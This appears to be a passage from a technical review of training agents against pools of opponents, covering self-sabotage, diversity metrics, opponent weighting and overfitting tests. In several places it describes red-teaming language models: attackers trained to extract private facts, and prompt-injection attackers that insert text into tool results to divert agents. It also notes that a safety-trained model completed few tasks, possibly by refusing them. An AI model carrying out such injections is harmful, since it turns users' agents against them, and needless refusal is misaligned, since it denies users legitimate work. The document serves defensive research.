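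Training reduced the leakage of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 57.7% to 19.0% on average over three runs. In a run where the judge scored replies without the opponent's guesses, leakage fell only to 41.6%, so the opponent contributed much of the gain. One agent trained against Qwen kept 86.5% of its improvement against a new opponent, Claude Haiku 4.5. But Huang and colleagues report no training run at a single temperature, so these results don't show that varying the temperature helped.

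Huang and colleagues tested whether the temperatures produce different attacks. Against a partly trained agent, the opponent recovered between 432 and 477 private facts at each temperature, and 601 when they pooled all four attempts. However, four attempts at the same temperature would also recover more facts than a single attempt, and they don't compare the pooled total with that.

A second test tracked the variety of the opponent's replies during training, measured as the share of two-word sequences that were distinct. This share ranged from 0.41 at the lowest temperature to 0.45 at the highest. In one run, the temperatures ranked in the same order at all eight checkpoints, and variety did not decline. The test measures variety in wording, not in tactics. It is also fairly easy to pass, because the opponent's weights never changed and its variety could fall only if the agent's replies changed.

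The agent in that second test had trained against Claude Haiku 4.5 and still leaked 37.3% at the end, so a better-defended agent might draw less varied attacks. Its reward never differed by more than 0.016 between temperatures. Huang and colleagues conclude that training didn't favour any one temperature, but this result would also appear if all four temperatures posed nearly the same problem.

Changing the opponent's model may add more variety than changing its temperature. The agent trained against Haiku leaked almost twice as much as those trained against Qwen. But the evaluation used Qwen as the opponent for every agent, which favours those trained against it, and the Haiku figure comes from a single run.

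### Self-sabotage and rational policy gradient

Rewarding policies for being different, or for making others do badly, can teach them to play senselessly. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage: a policy acts against its own interest in the game because the training objective rewards something else. In their example of a cooperative game, one player chooses a row of the table, the other chooses a column, and both receive the payoff shown there.

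| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a developer wants two teams with different strategies. An existing method, adversarial diversity, rewards each team for scoring well when its own members play together and badly when they play with the other team's. The sensible solution is for one team to play A and C and the other B and E. Each team then scores 1, and both mixed pairs score 0. If the first team replaces C with D, its own score drops only to 0.9, but the mixed pair of B and D scores −1. With the weight of 0.25 that Lauffer and colleagues give mixed scores in their experiments, the switch raises the training objective from 2 to 1.9 + 0.25 = 2.15. D scores less than C whatever the partner does, so the switch raises the objective only by sabotaging play with the other team.

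Self-sabotage can also happen in competitive games. In the sumo match, where a draw penalizes each side as much as a loss, an opponent trained only to lower the learner's reward would have no reason to prefer winning to stalling. This objective is safe in a strictly zero-sum game, but a bonus for being different could still cause self-sabotage there. For example, it could teach a poker player to fold good hands just to be unlike its predecessors. Wu and colleagues' method counters this by including the opponent's winnings in its objective, but a large enough bonus would outweigh them.

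Lauffer and colleagues' remedy, rational policy gradient, requires each policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. D fails this test because C is better with any partner. The requirement is hard to impose directly, so the method gives each policy a separate training partner, called a manipulator. The policy tries to maximise its own score with the manipulator. The manipulator pursues the developer's objective, such as low scores between teams, but can influence it only through what the policy learns. Each update has four steps:

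1. Copy the policies and train the copies for one or more steps with their manipulators.
2. Let the copies play each other and calculate the developer's objective.
3. Adjust each manipulator by differentiating that objective through the copies' training steps.
4. Train the actual policies for one step with their manipulators.

The policies also practice a little with the partners they will face in evaluation, so that they don't fail merely because those partners are unfamiliar. After training, the developer discards the manipulators.

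The table gives results from one of the simple kitchens in Overcooked. CoMeDi is an earlier attempt to prevent sabotage by keeping policies from detecting whether they are playing with their own team.

| Method | Score within a team | Score in mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

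With the first two methods, the cooks stood in front of the plate dispenser to stop partners from the other team finishing a dish, which made the teams' strategies look incompatible. With rational policy gradient, mixed pairs did as well as the original teams, which suggests that this kitchen allows very little variety in strategy. In another game, where two players earn points by collecting coins of the same colour, rational policy gradient found two conventions, one for each colour. Mixed pairs scored less than the original teams but still earned points, because the agents responded to the mismatch by collecting a matching coin.

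Rational policy gradient can also train an adversary against a frozen policy. One frozen policy, playing a cook, scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an adversary that moved anticlockwise around the kitchen, because it relied on its partner moving clockwise. Moving anticlockwise is a reasonable way to play, so an ordinary partner could trigger the same weakness.

Training with the method doesn't always remove such weaknesses. In a version of the coin game where the agents can't see each other, the strongest attack cut the reward of a self-play policy from 0.98 to 0.16, and that of a policy trained with adversarial diversity and rational policy gradient from 0.98 to 0.25. Another variant trains the adversary to find partners with whom a second agent does well and the learner does badly. The reward of a learner trained this way fell only from 0.93 to 0.84.

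Lauffer and colleagues report that adversarial diversity roughly doubles the training time because it trains twice as many agents, and that adding manipulators makes training about three times slower again. The manipulators' gradient estimates are noisy and need large batches. There is also no proof that training ends with policies that meet the requirement.

### Comparing opponents by their results

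A cross-play matrix can reveal redundant opponents. The developer puts the candidates in the rows and a set of test policies in the columns, then fills each cell with the average score from many games. If two rows are nearly identical, both opponents are about equally hard for every test policy, and one may be unnecessary, though two opponents can win equally often by different means. The candidates' score against each other is less informative, because quite different players may split their games evenly.

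The matrix grows with the square of the number of policies. Lauffer and colleagues matched 30 policies with each other and averaged the scores from 1,000 games per cell, which took 900,000 games for each kitchen. In a cooperative game, low scores may also come from sabotage, so the developer should watch some of the games.

An Elo rating reduces these results to one number per player. The formula predicts that player A will score 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)) on average against player B, where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.91. Cai and colleagues played their rock-paper-scissors opponents against each other and found that the ratings covered a broad range fairly evenly. Elo is suitable for comparing difficulty in this way, but it doesn't show whether the opponents have different styles.

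Elo fails when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively, each wins one match and loses one. They all get the same rating, so Elo predicts even matches, although the same player wins every time any two of them meet. If a second scissors player joins, rock scores 2 points out of three matches, each scissors player 1.5 and paper 1. Rock then gets the highest rating and paper the lowest, even though paper always beats rock. A developer who dropped the lowest-rated opponent would remove the only one that beats rock.

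### Comparing opponents by their behaviour

Action-distribution distance compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action in the same situation. A common version, total variation distance, adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum. The earlier version of the sumo opponent stood still 75% of the time and the later version 25%, and both otherwise sidestepped, so their distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. That difference more than halved the success rate of the learner's lunge. Two opponents that differ only in how they wave an arm could also have a distance of 0.5 without affecting the lunge. The choice of situations also matters, because two opponents may act alike in the centre of the ring and differently near the edge.

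For text, the probabilities of individual words reveal little about tactics, so developers compare embeddings instead. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar texts usually close together. The distance between two texts is often 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Attack diversity retention uses such distances to measure how much variety an attacker keeps during training:

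retention = (mean pairwise distance within a task after training) / (mean pairwise distance within a task before training)

A task could be one harmful behaviour that the attacker tries to elicit. If the attacker writes 16 prompts per task, the developer averages the distance over the 120 pairs in each task, then averages across tasks. If the result falls from 0.40 to 0.10, retention is 0.25. The developer compares prompts only within a task so that differences in subject don't count as variety in the attacks.

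Retention is sensitive to text length. As a simplified model, suppose an embedding is the sum of a prompt's word vectors. Each prompt has 10 words of its own and k words of padding that every prompt shares. A prompt's own words all point in the same direction, which is unrelated to the direction of any other prompt's own words. The distance between any two prompts is then 100/(100 + k²). If training increases the padding from 10 to 30 words, the distance falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so retention is 0.2 even though the distinctive part of each attack hasn't changed. Real embedding models are more complicated, but developers should still compare prompts of similar length. They should do the same when measuring the share of distinct two-word sequences, which tends to fall as texts get longer.

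When a developer can sort attacks into named strategies, the effective number measures how evenly the attacker uses them. It is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each strategy's share. If an attacker uses four strategies 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time, the entropy is 0.250 + 3 × 0.230 = 0.940, and the effective number is e^0.940, or about 2.6. If it uses all four equally, the effective number is 4. Huang and colleagues report an effective number of 25.96 for the 27 types of scenario in their dataset that test leakage, so those types are almost equally common.

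The effective number depends on how the developer groups the attacks into strategies. If two of the rarer strategies turn out to be the same trick in different wording, the shares become 70%, 20% and 10%, and the effective number drops from 2.6 to 2.2.

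## Mixing several frozen opponents

When a developer has several frozen opponents that call for different responses, the training program draws one for each episode, choosing opponent i with probability w_i. The opponents and these weights together determine which policy scores best.

### A best response to the mixture

Let U(π, i) be the average total reward that a policy π earns against opponent i. The procedure looks for the policy that maximises

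J(π) = Σ_i w_i · U(π, i)

where the weights w_i add up to 1. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adopt the same kind of objective and describe a fixed set of unchanging opponents as established practice in their field. The slope of J is the weighted average of the slopes against the individual opponents, so an update based on randomly drawn episodes points in the right direction on average. A policy that maximises J is a best response to the mixture. The formula has no term for behaving unpredictably, or for doing well against anyone outside the pool.

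In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose each episode is a single game and the program draws an opponent that always plays rock 50% of the time, one that always plays paper 30% of the time, and one that always plays scissors 20% of the time. Rock then earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 per game, paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and scissors earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The best reply is to play paper every time, and any mixture of moves earns less. But this policy loses every game to a new player who always chooses scissors. The learner met such a player in a fifth of its training games, but switching moves to avoid those losses would have lowered its average score.

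If the program draws the three players equally often, every policy earns zero on average, so nothing pushes the learner towards the equilibrium.

In a single game, only the average of the opponents' choices matters to the learner. A thousand different players whose choices average 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors pose the same problem as the first three did, and the learner can end up completely predictable.

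In longer games, the average can hide a complete failure against one opponent. Suppose a pool has nine equally weighted opponents. A policy that always beats eight of them and always loses to the ninth wins 89% of its episodes. A policy that beats each of the nine 85% of the time has a lower J, even though it has no such weakness.

Duplicate opponents also change the weights. If seven of ten opponents have learned the same strategy, drawing evenly from the ten gives that strategy a weight of 70%. A developer can avoid this by keeping one opponent for each distinct strategy, or by dividing the weight equally among strategies and then among the copies of each.

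### When the learner can recognise its opponent

Tang and colleagues note that a mixed pool can't produce an adaptive learner in a game with only one move, because the learner has to act before it knows anything about its opponent. Suppose the same three players, in the same 50/30/20 proportions, play ten-round matches against a learner that remembers earlier rounds. Always playing paper earns an average of 3 points per match. A learner that plays paper first, sees the opponent's move and beats that move in the other nine rounds earns an average of 0.3 + 9 = 9.3 points.

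The learner can follow more than one rule to earn those 9.3 points. It could keep playing whatever beats the opponent's first move, or always play whatever beats the opponent's most recent move. Both rules produce the same moves against opponents who never change theirs, but they differ against new opponents who do.

| Opponent over ten rounds | Beat the first move | Beat the most recent move |
|---|---|---|
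| The training pool, on average | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Rock five times, then scissors five times | 0 | 8 |
| Rock, scissors, paper, repeated in that order | 1 | −8 |

Training against the pool does not favour either rule. Which one the learner acquires depends on the network's design and on chance, so recognising opponents improves the training score but does not determine how the learner will respond to an opponent outside the pool.

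Most opponents can't be identified from a single move. Suppose the pool contains both versions of the sumo opponent described above, with equal weights. The earlier version stands still 75% of the time and the later version 25%, so the learner's lunge starts with a 45% chance of success. If the opponent stands still three times in a row, the probability that it is the earlier version is 0.75³ / (0.75³ + 0.25³) = 27/28, or about 96%. A lunge then has about a 61% chance of success, close to the 62.5% it would have against the earlier version. The pool's weights are the starting probabilities in this calculation, so they matter less as the learner sees more moves.

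Tang and colleagues trained a learner of this kind with a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. They left the opponent's identity out of the policy's input so that the learner had to work out its opponent's strategy from what it observed. They did give the identity to the value network, which they used only during training, and gave that network a separate output for each opponent. This made training much more stable.

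A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and the learner faces two opponents equally often, beating one 90% of the time and the other 10%. A value network that isn't told which opponent it faces predicts 0 for both, and the outcomes have a variance of 1 around that prediction. If it is told, it predicts 0.8 for one and −0.8 for the other, and the variance falls to 0.36. The algorithm then no longer treats the luck of drawing a weak opponent as good play.

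Tang and colleagues tested the approach in the grid game where two players can catch a monster together or eat apples alone. They took policies from eight reward-randomised runs, trained the learner with half of them as partners and tested it with the other half. Both halves covered the same four behaviours: chasing the monster, chasing it while avoiding the other player, hunting it with the other player, and eating only apples. With the new partner that hunted jointly, the learner averaged 20.9 joint catches and 3.3 apples. With the new partner that ate only apples, it averaged 2.7 joint catches and 13.6 apples.

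The results with the other two partners were much less consistent. The learner averaged 16.3 joint catches with the partner that simply chased the monster, but the standard deviation across three training runs was 19.2. With a spread that wide, the weakest run can't have averaged more than about five. The same pool therefore produced a learner that cooperated with this partner often in some runs and seldom in others.

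In Agar.io, a game in which cells eat smaller cells, Tang and colleagues trained a learner with only two partners, one that tended to cooperate and one that tended to attack. They then tested it with two new partners of the same kinds, swapping them halfway through each episode. When an attacking partner replaced a cooperative one, the learner averaged 0.7 points in the second half, while a specialist in competing scored 0.8 and a specialist in cooperating scored −0.2. When the swap went the other way, the learner scored 2.5, compared with 3.6 for the cooperative specialist and 1.1 for the competitive one. No training episode had included a swap, so the learner had learned to respond more to its partner's recent moves than to its first ones. These scores are rough, since they come from three training runs and have standard deviations of about 0.7.

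More recently, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues looked for signs inside the learner that it recognizes its opponent. They trained four recurrent encoders to predict the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, the future state and the learner's own future rewards. Another network learned how much weight to give each encoder, and the result became an extra input to the policy. They then froze the encoders and trained a linear classifier to identify the opponent from their output, using 1,600 episodes for training and 400 others for testing. In all three environments, the classifier did well above chance, and better than it did with an untrained encoder. It succeeded even when given only the output of the encoder that predicted the learner's own rewards.

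Their method generally matched or beat the alternatives, and its lead was clearest when the opponents were most diverse. One alternative was a standard policy with neither an opponent model nor memory, so we can't tell how much of its lower scores came from not modelling opponents and how much from not remembering the episode. In a predator-prey game with a less varied pool of opponents, an opponent-modelling method that predicts future states did worse than this standard policy.

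### Nine fixed opponents in StarCraft II

Li and colleagues, who ran the contests between pairs of learning teams described earlier, also trained teams against a fixed mixture of opponents. In their test bed, the StarCraft II Battle Arena (SC2BA), each team has 3 to 25 units, and each unit sees only its surroundings and chooses whether to move, attack or stop. Of the eight algorithms, five (QMIX, VDN, QPLEX, QTRAN and IQL) learn the values of actions, and three (DOP, FOP and COMA) adjust a policy with the help of a value network.

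For the mixture, Li and colleagues trained one model with each algorithm and froze it. These models and the game's built-in bot formed a pool of nine opponents. The program drew one at random for each battle while a new learner trained. The learner trained for 2 million steps, compared with 10 million for the two learning teams in the paired mode. Li and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and usually reported the median win rate.

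They did not update the pool because they considered training several opposing models together too complicated for this study, and they leave it as an open problem. The experiment was therefore not designed to test whether freezing the pool gives better results than letting it learn.

Win rates against the frozen mixture rose fairly steadily for all eight algorithms, and DOP's reached an average of about 80% across ten scenarios. Win rates fluctuated more in the paired mode. Li and colleagues attribute the steadier progress against the mixture to its opponents staying the same.

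That explanation fits the theory, but part of the contrast comes from the scoring. The average win rate of paired teams can't exceed 50%, so they can all improve without any of their win rates rising. Win rates against frozen opponents don't have this limit. The smaller fluctuations are better evidence that the fixed pool made training steadier, although the two modes also differed in length.

The mixture was still difficult for some learners. COMA and IQL won less than 40% of their battles in two of the larger scenarios. When five marines fought six, no algorithm won more than half its battles. DOP's 80% win rate could also hide large differences between opponents, since a team that always beat seven of the nine and always lost to the other two would win 78% of its battles.

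Li and colleagues tested whether training against varied opponents helps against a familiar one. They trained DOP and QMIX against either the built-in bot alone or the mixture, then tested both versions against the bot. In three of the four scenarios, the teams trained against the mixture found winning strategies faster. In one of those three, which had eight marines on each side, the team trained against the bot alone eventually won every battle, while the team trained against the mixture won slightly fewer.

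The bot was one of the nine opponents in the pool, so this does not test the team against a new opponent. But a team that trained on the mixture met the bot in only about one battle in nine. If battles lasted about equally long, it had around 220,000 steps of practice against the bot, compared with 2 million for the other team. It still learned faster, so it must have gained something useful from the other eight opponents. Some of them may have been easier to beat, which would have given the team more early wins to learn from.

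A second test covered all eight algorithms. In each scenario, Li and colleagues matched the teams trained in the paired mode and those trained on the mixture against teams trained only on the bot. Both groups won more often than the bot-trained teams, and the paired group did slightly better than the mixture. Li and colleagues conclude that a changing opponent forces a learner to develop strategies that also work against unfamiliar opponents.

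That comparison is weak because the paired teams trained for five times as long and led only slightly. The experiment would need mixture runs of 10 million steps, or paired teams saved after 2 million, to separate the effect of a learning opponent from the effect of extra training. These budgets also exclude the pool's own training. If each of the eight frozen models trained for 2 million steps, the pool required 16 million steps per scenario before any learner started, although all eight learners could share it.

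The test opponents also lacked variety, since all of them had learned by fighting the same bot. The frozen pool probably contained similar players, because Li and colleagues give training against the bot as their example of how to prepare an opponent. If so, the mixture group had already practised against teams like the test opponents, and the paired group did well without that practice. Neither group played against a human or an adversary trained specifically to beat it.

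Li and colleagues also compared how varied the learners had become. They recorded each team's joint actions over 100 battles and used principal component analysis to reduce the data to the two dimensions in which it varied most. A clustering algorithm then grouped nearby points. Teams trained on the mixture showed more variety than those trained on the bot, and the paired teams showed slightly more still.

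A two-dimensional plot can easily miss differences of this size. If the actions varied equally in ten independent directions, the plot would show only 20% of the variation, and tactics that differed only in the other eight directions would overlap. The number of clusters also depends on how close two points must be for the algorithm to group them. Variety in actions isn't necessarily useful, since the actions of a team that moved at random would also spread out. The clusters are consistent with the win rates, but they add little support to the claim that learning opponents produce more varied learners than a frozen mixture does.

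### How often to draw each opponent

Developers usually start by giving every opponent an equal share of games, but the learner then spends as much time on opponents it always beats as on those it still loses to. A developer can instead periodically measure the learner's win rate p against each opponent and adjust the shares. One rule makes each share proportional to (1 − p)², which favours the hardest opponents. Another uses p(1 − p), which favours those closest to an even match. The table shows the shares for three opponents that the learner beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time.

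| Rule | Beaten 90% of the time | Beaten 50% | Beaten 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Harder opponents more often, (1 − p)² | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| Even matches more often, p(1 − p) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Worst case only | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The p(1 − p) rule assigns the most practice to opponents against which rewards vary most. The (1 − p)² rule assigns three-quarters of the episodes to an opponent that the learner rarely beats. This makes sense if the learner can still improve against that opponent, but otherwise most of the training time is wasted.

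Under both rules, the learner can also forget how to beat opponents it rarely plays. Under (1 − p)², the easiest opponent appears in about 9 of every 1,000 episodes, so it would take many episodes to detect that the learner had started losing to it. Giving every opponent a minimum share of episodes limits this risk.

A developer can also raise the difficulty on a schedule, starting with opponents that the learner sometimes beats and adding stronger ones later. This gives a beginner some wins to learn from. But changing the mix of opponents changes the objective, and a run that ends with only the strongest opponents optimizes the learner for playing only them. The developer can avoid this by returning to the intended mix for the last part of training.

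Worst-case weighting goes furthest, giving all the weight to whichever opponent the learner currently does worst against. The learner then maximises its lowest score, min_i U(π, i), instead of its average. For example, a pool might have one player who always chooses rock and one who always chooses paper. With equal weights, the learner always plays paper, which earns 1 against the rock player and 0 against the paper player. To maximise its lowest score, it plays paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third, which earns 1/3 against both. This policy is still exploitable because no player in the pool beats paper. A new scissors player would win an average of 2/3 of a point per game against it, compared with a full point against a learner that always plays paper.

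If the pool also includes a player who always chooses scissors, the uniform mixture has the highest guaranteed score, since any other policy loses on average to one of the three players. Worst-case weighting can therefore push a learner towards equilibrium where equal weights can't, but only if the weights keep responding to the learner. If the developer calculated the worst-case weights in advance and fixed them at one third each, every policy would again earn zero. Weights that respond to the learner act as a learning opponent, even though every player in the pool is frozen, so the circling seen in the xy game can return. The learner's average policy may then be safer than its latest one.

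Worst-case weighting would also give the learner nothing to learn if one opponent were impossible to beat. Li and colleagues remark that nine marines can't defeat ten in StarCraft II. If one opponent always had such an advantage, the learner's lowest score would be the same whatever it did. The developer could instead give more weight to the opponents against which the learner falls furthest short of the best score known to be possible. Finding those best scores may require a separate training run for each opponent.

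Changing how often the program draws each opponent disrupts training less than changing the opponents themselves. A lunge still works 62.5% of the time against the earlier sumo opponent no matter how often the program draws that opponent, so old records of its responses stay accurate. An algorithm with a replay buffer can store experience separately for each opponent and sample it in the new proportions.

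Direct comparisons of these rules on frozen pools are hard to find. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence, from a group of language models trained through duels. Two models answer the same instruction, the other models score the answers, and the models then train on the results. All of them keep learning, so the pool isn't frozen. A duel also involves less interaction than a sumo match, because neither model responds to the other's answer.

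One experiment compared four ways of choosing opponents for eight models that trained on mathematics problems. Each model has a rating that rises and falls with its results. By default, the program starts with pairs whose ratings are far apart and gradually moves to closer ones. The other three methods were the opposite schedule and two rules that did not change during training.

| How the program paired the models | Test score | Training iterations |
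|---|---|---|
| Rating gap widens during training | 0.878 | 2 |
| Always the smallest gap | 0.875 | 2 |
| Rating gap narrows during training (default) | 0.865 | 8 |
| Always the largest gap | 0.861 | 2 |
| Single-model baseline | 0.857 | None |

Hahn and colleagues suggest that gradually concentrating on harder opponents helps, but they warn that the final scores are not directly comparable. At 64 duels per iteration, the default run had 512 duels and the others had 128, so the default's lower score may reflect the extra training rather than the pairing rule. The winning run also had only two iterations, so its schedule could do little more than use one gap and then another, which hardly tests a gradual change.

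The differences are also small. On the 956-problem test, the best and worst pairing rules are about 16 problems apart. For a score near 0.87, sampling error gives a 95% margin of roughly 0.02 either way, which is more than the difference between the rules. The main results list scores of 0.884 and 0.889 for the same group of models and the same test, compared with 0.865 for the default here, so whatever caused that gap matters at least as much as the choice of opponents.

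The rule uses the size of the rating gap and ignores its direction, so a wider gap means a harder opponent for the weaker model but an easier one for the stronger model. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about whether a learner should face strong opponents early or late.

Hahn and colleagues have somewhat better evidence for adaptive weights from how they choose instructions. Their program uses a bandit algorithm that raises the weight of instructions that have recently produced useful duels. It also divides 20% of the probability equally among all 64 instructions, so none falls below about 0.3%. With nine opponents, the same rule would give each at least 2.2%.

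An earlier method, Sparta Alignment, draws instructions uniformly and trains on pairs of better and worse answers. With the same kind of training, the adaptive method averaged 0.548 over 12 benchmarks in one group of models, compared with 0.524 for Sparta. The averages were 0.540 and 0.533 in a second group, and 0.576 and 0.579 in a third. The adaptive method also matches opponents differently, so the adaptive weights may not account for all of the gains. Until someone runs a similar comparison on frozen opponents, uniform weights with a check on the score against each opponent are a reasonable default.

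### Adversary populations and the number of opponents

Researchers in simulated control tried mixtures several years earlier. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky et al., 2020) found that new adversaries could easily exploit a policy that had trained against only one. The researchers instead started several adversaries from different random weights and drew one uniformly for each episode. The resulting policies coped better with changes in the simulated physics. They were about as robust as policies trained with domain randomisation, which varies physical properties such as friction and mass at random during training.

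Those adversaries kept learning, as they do in Schott and colleagues' later procedure, so the result supports using several adversaries but isn't evidence for freezing them. If ten learning adversaries share the episodes equally, each gets only a tenth of the experience and may improve slowly. Frozen opponents avoid this problem because they don't learn, but the learner still gets less practice against each one as the pool grows.

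There is no general rule for how many frozen opponents are enough. Training against every possible opponent is impractical in all but the smallest games. For example, an opponent that chooses one of three actions in each of ten situations has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible deterministic policies. A learner can do well with far fewer opponents if the same response is best against many of those policies.

The number of opponents needed also depends on how the developer finds them. If one training run in ten produces a certain strategy, a pool built from nine independent runs will miss it 39% of the time.

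Experiments have used small pools. Tang and colleagues got useful adaptation in Agar.io from two training partners, but tested it only with new partners of the same two kinds. Li and colleagues used nine opponents and didn't vary the number. Hahn and colleagues compared groups of 4, 6 and 8 language models on mathematics problems and got scores of 0.875, 0.880 and 0.865. They suggest that a large group dilutes the competition each model receives. If the number of duels stayed at 64 per iteration, each model took part in about 32 duels in the smallest group and 16 in the largest, which could explain a drop by itself. The differences are also within sampling error, and these models were all learning rather than frozen.

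None of these studies varies the number of frozen opponents while keeping the range of behaviours and the amount of practice per opponent the same. A developer can still roughly estimate how many opponents a particular game needs by adding them one at a time and testing the learner against each new one before training on it. If the learner does well against several new opponents in a row, adding more from the same source is unlikely to help much, though opponents made in a different way might still expose a weakness.

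## Testing whether the learner has only learned to beat its pool

A learner's score against its frozen opponents measures how well it has solved the training problem, but not how well it would do against other opponents. A developer can check the training logs for warning signs, then run increasingly difficult tests.

### Warning signs in the training logs

The clearest sign of overfitting is that the learner's win rate approaches 100% against the pool while its results against other opponents stay flat. To see this, the developer has to keep some opponents out of training and regularly test the learner against them.

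*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for language models that use tools to complete a user's task. An attacker tries to divert the model by adding text to what a tool returns. The researchers trained a defender, Qwen3.5-9B, against a fixed set of attack templates with each of two learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. They then tested it against those templates and against an attacker that revises its text as the task proceeds.

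| Defender | Attack success rate, fixed templates | Attack success rate, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.1% | 41.3% |
| Trained with GRPO | 6.2% | 39.8% |
| Trained with PPO | 5.0% | 31.0% |

Both algorithms more than halved the success rate of the templates, but GRPO's gain almost disappeared against the adaptive attacker. The GRPO defender is the checkpoint from step 50, where its training reward peaked. Choosing a checkpoint by its score against the pool favours policies that fit the pool. Choosing by results against held-out opponents is safer, but the developer then needs another set of opponents for the final test.

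A second sign is that rewards stop differing between episodes. Like the language-model attacker described earlier, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares the rewards of several episodes from the same starting point. The advantage of episode i is

A_i = (R_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and the learner wins six of eight episodes. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so each win has an advantage of 0.58 and each loss −1.73. If the learner wins or loses all eight, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the gradient. (Programs usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

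If episodes are independent and equally hard, the share of groups with identical rewards rises quickly with the win rate.

| Win rate against the pool | Groups of eight with identical rewards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Learning can stop even earlier if every episode in a group has the same opponent. A learner that always beats nine opponents and always loses to a tenth wins 90% of its episodes, but the rewards within each group are identical, so it gets no gradient from the tenth opponent, the one it most needs to learn from.

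The developer should log the share of groups with identical rewards, because the size of the update can be misleading. If the training objective includes a KL penalty, the penalty can still change the policy when all the advantages are zero. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. If a judge gives seven answers 0.99 and one 0.98, the lower-scoring answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the only loss in eight games.

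A third sign is that the learner wins nearly all its games with one trick. The effective number of strategies, described earlier, would then fall towards 1. But the trick may really be the best response to every opponent, so the developer should test it against an opponent built to counter it.

A language-model defender can also get a good safety score by doing very little. Zhang and colleagues tested an existing safety-trained model against adaptive attacks, and only 2.4% succeeded. But when there was no attack, the model completed just 7.6% of tasks, while the untrained Qwen model completed 77.9%. The two models differ in other ways, and these totals don't show whether the safety-trained model refused tasks or failed at them.

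### Opponents the learner has never met

The easiest test is to hold out some opponents from the same source. A developer who has trained twelve opponents with different random seeds can set four aside at random and train the learner against the other eight. If the learner then beats those eight 95% of the time and the held-out four 70% of the time, it has learned something specific to the eight.

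The number of held-out opponents matters more than the number of games. If the learner beats all ten held-out opponents, then at 95% confidence, up to 26% of opponents from the same source could still beat it, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Playing thousands more games against the same ten doesn't reduce this figure.

A learner can pass this test and still have a weakness that no opponent from that source exploits. Tang and colleagues' held-out partners, for instance, covered the same four behaviours as the training partners. A harder test uses human players, or opponents trained with a different algorithm, reward or base model. These opponents should be competent, because a learner may beat a weak opponent even if its style is unfamiliar.

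Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) show in *Adversarial Policies* how much this test can miss. They took policies that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play for sumo and other simulated contests, and matched them with one opponent that moved at random and another that applied no force. These opponents won 30% to 50% of games in a penalty shootout but less than 1% in sumo and a blocking game, so the policies coped well with strange behaviour in those two games. The same policies often lost to adversaries trained specifically to beat them.

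### A cross-play matrix of saved checkpoints

When both sides learn, the score between them can hide their progress. A cross-play matrix can reveal it by giving the scores when frozen checkpoints from different stages of training play each other. Each row has a single defender, so any difference along it comes from the attacker, while differences down a column come from the defender.

Zhang and colleagues built such a matrix from six attackers and six defenders, counting only runs in which the attacker had a chance to act. CoER trains both sides with reinforcement learning against current and earlier opponents. It then fine-tunes the defender on examples of stronger models completing tasks safely under attack.

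Against the original, untrained defender, the untrained attacker succeeded 38.8% of the time. Its success rate rose to 49.6% after it learned from examples of successful attacks, and to 65.7% after reinforcement learning. The defender was the same each time, so the attacker had become stronger. The six attackers succeeded 0.18% to 0.47% of the time against the final CoER defender, and 15.1% to 31.3% of the time against a defender that had continued reinforcement learning without the final fine-tuning. CoER's low rates therefore don't come from facing weaker attackers.

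The attackers' ranking changed from one defender to another, so a single reference opponent would not have been enough. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of runs behind each cell. If each cell had about 1,187 runs, the number of cases in the test set, then 0.18% and 0.47% would be about two and six successful attacks, too few to rank the attackers. The matrix also comes from one training run.

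This test measures progress better than it measures generalisation. Attackers from the reinforcement-learning stage helped produce the examples for the final fine-tuning, so the defender had already learned from demonstrations made under related attacks. A matrix of saved checkpoints can show that a learner has forgotten how to beat an earlier opponent, or that the two sides are cycling through the same strategies, but it can't reveal a weakness that none of the saved opponents exploits.

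### Training a new adversary

The hardest test is to freeze the learner and train a new adversary against it from scratch. The learner then becomes the frozen opponent, and the adversary learns a best response to it.

The adversary's average payoff minus the equilibrium payoff is a lower bound on the learner's exploitability, apart from sampling error, because no adversary can score more than a best response does.

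For example, the scissors-heavy player described earlier has an exploitability of 0.4. Against that player, rock earns 0.4 per game and paper loses 0.4. An adversary that has only learned to play rock 80% of the time and paper 20% earns 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24. The developer would know from this result that the exploitability is at least 0.24. If the adversary never learned to favour rock, it might earn nothing, even though the player would still have the weakness.

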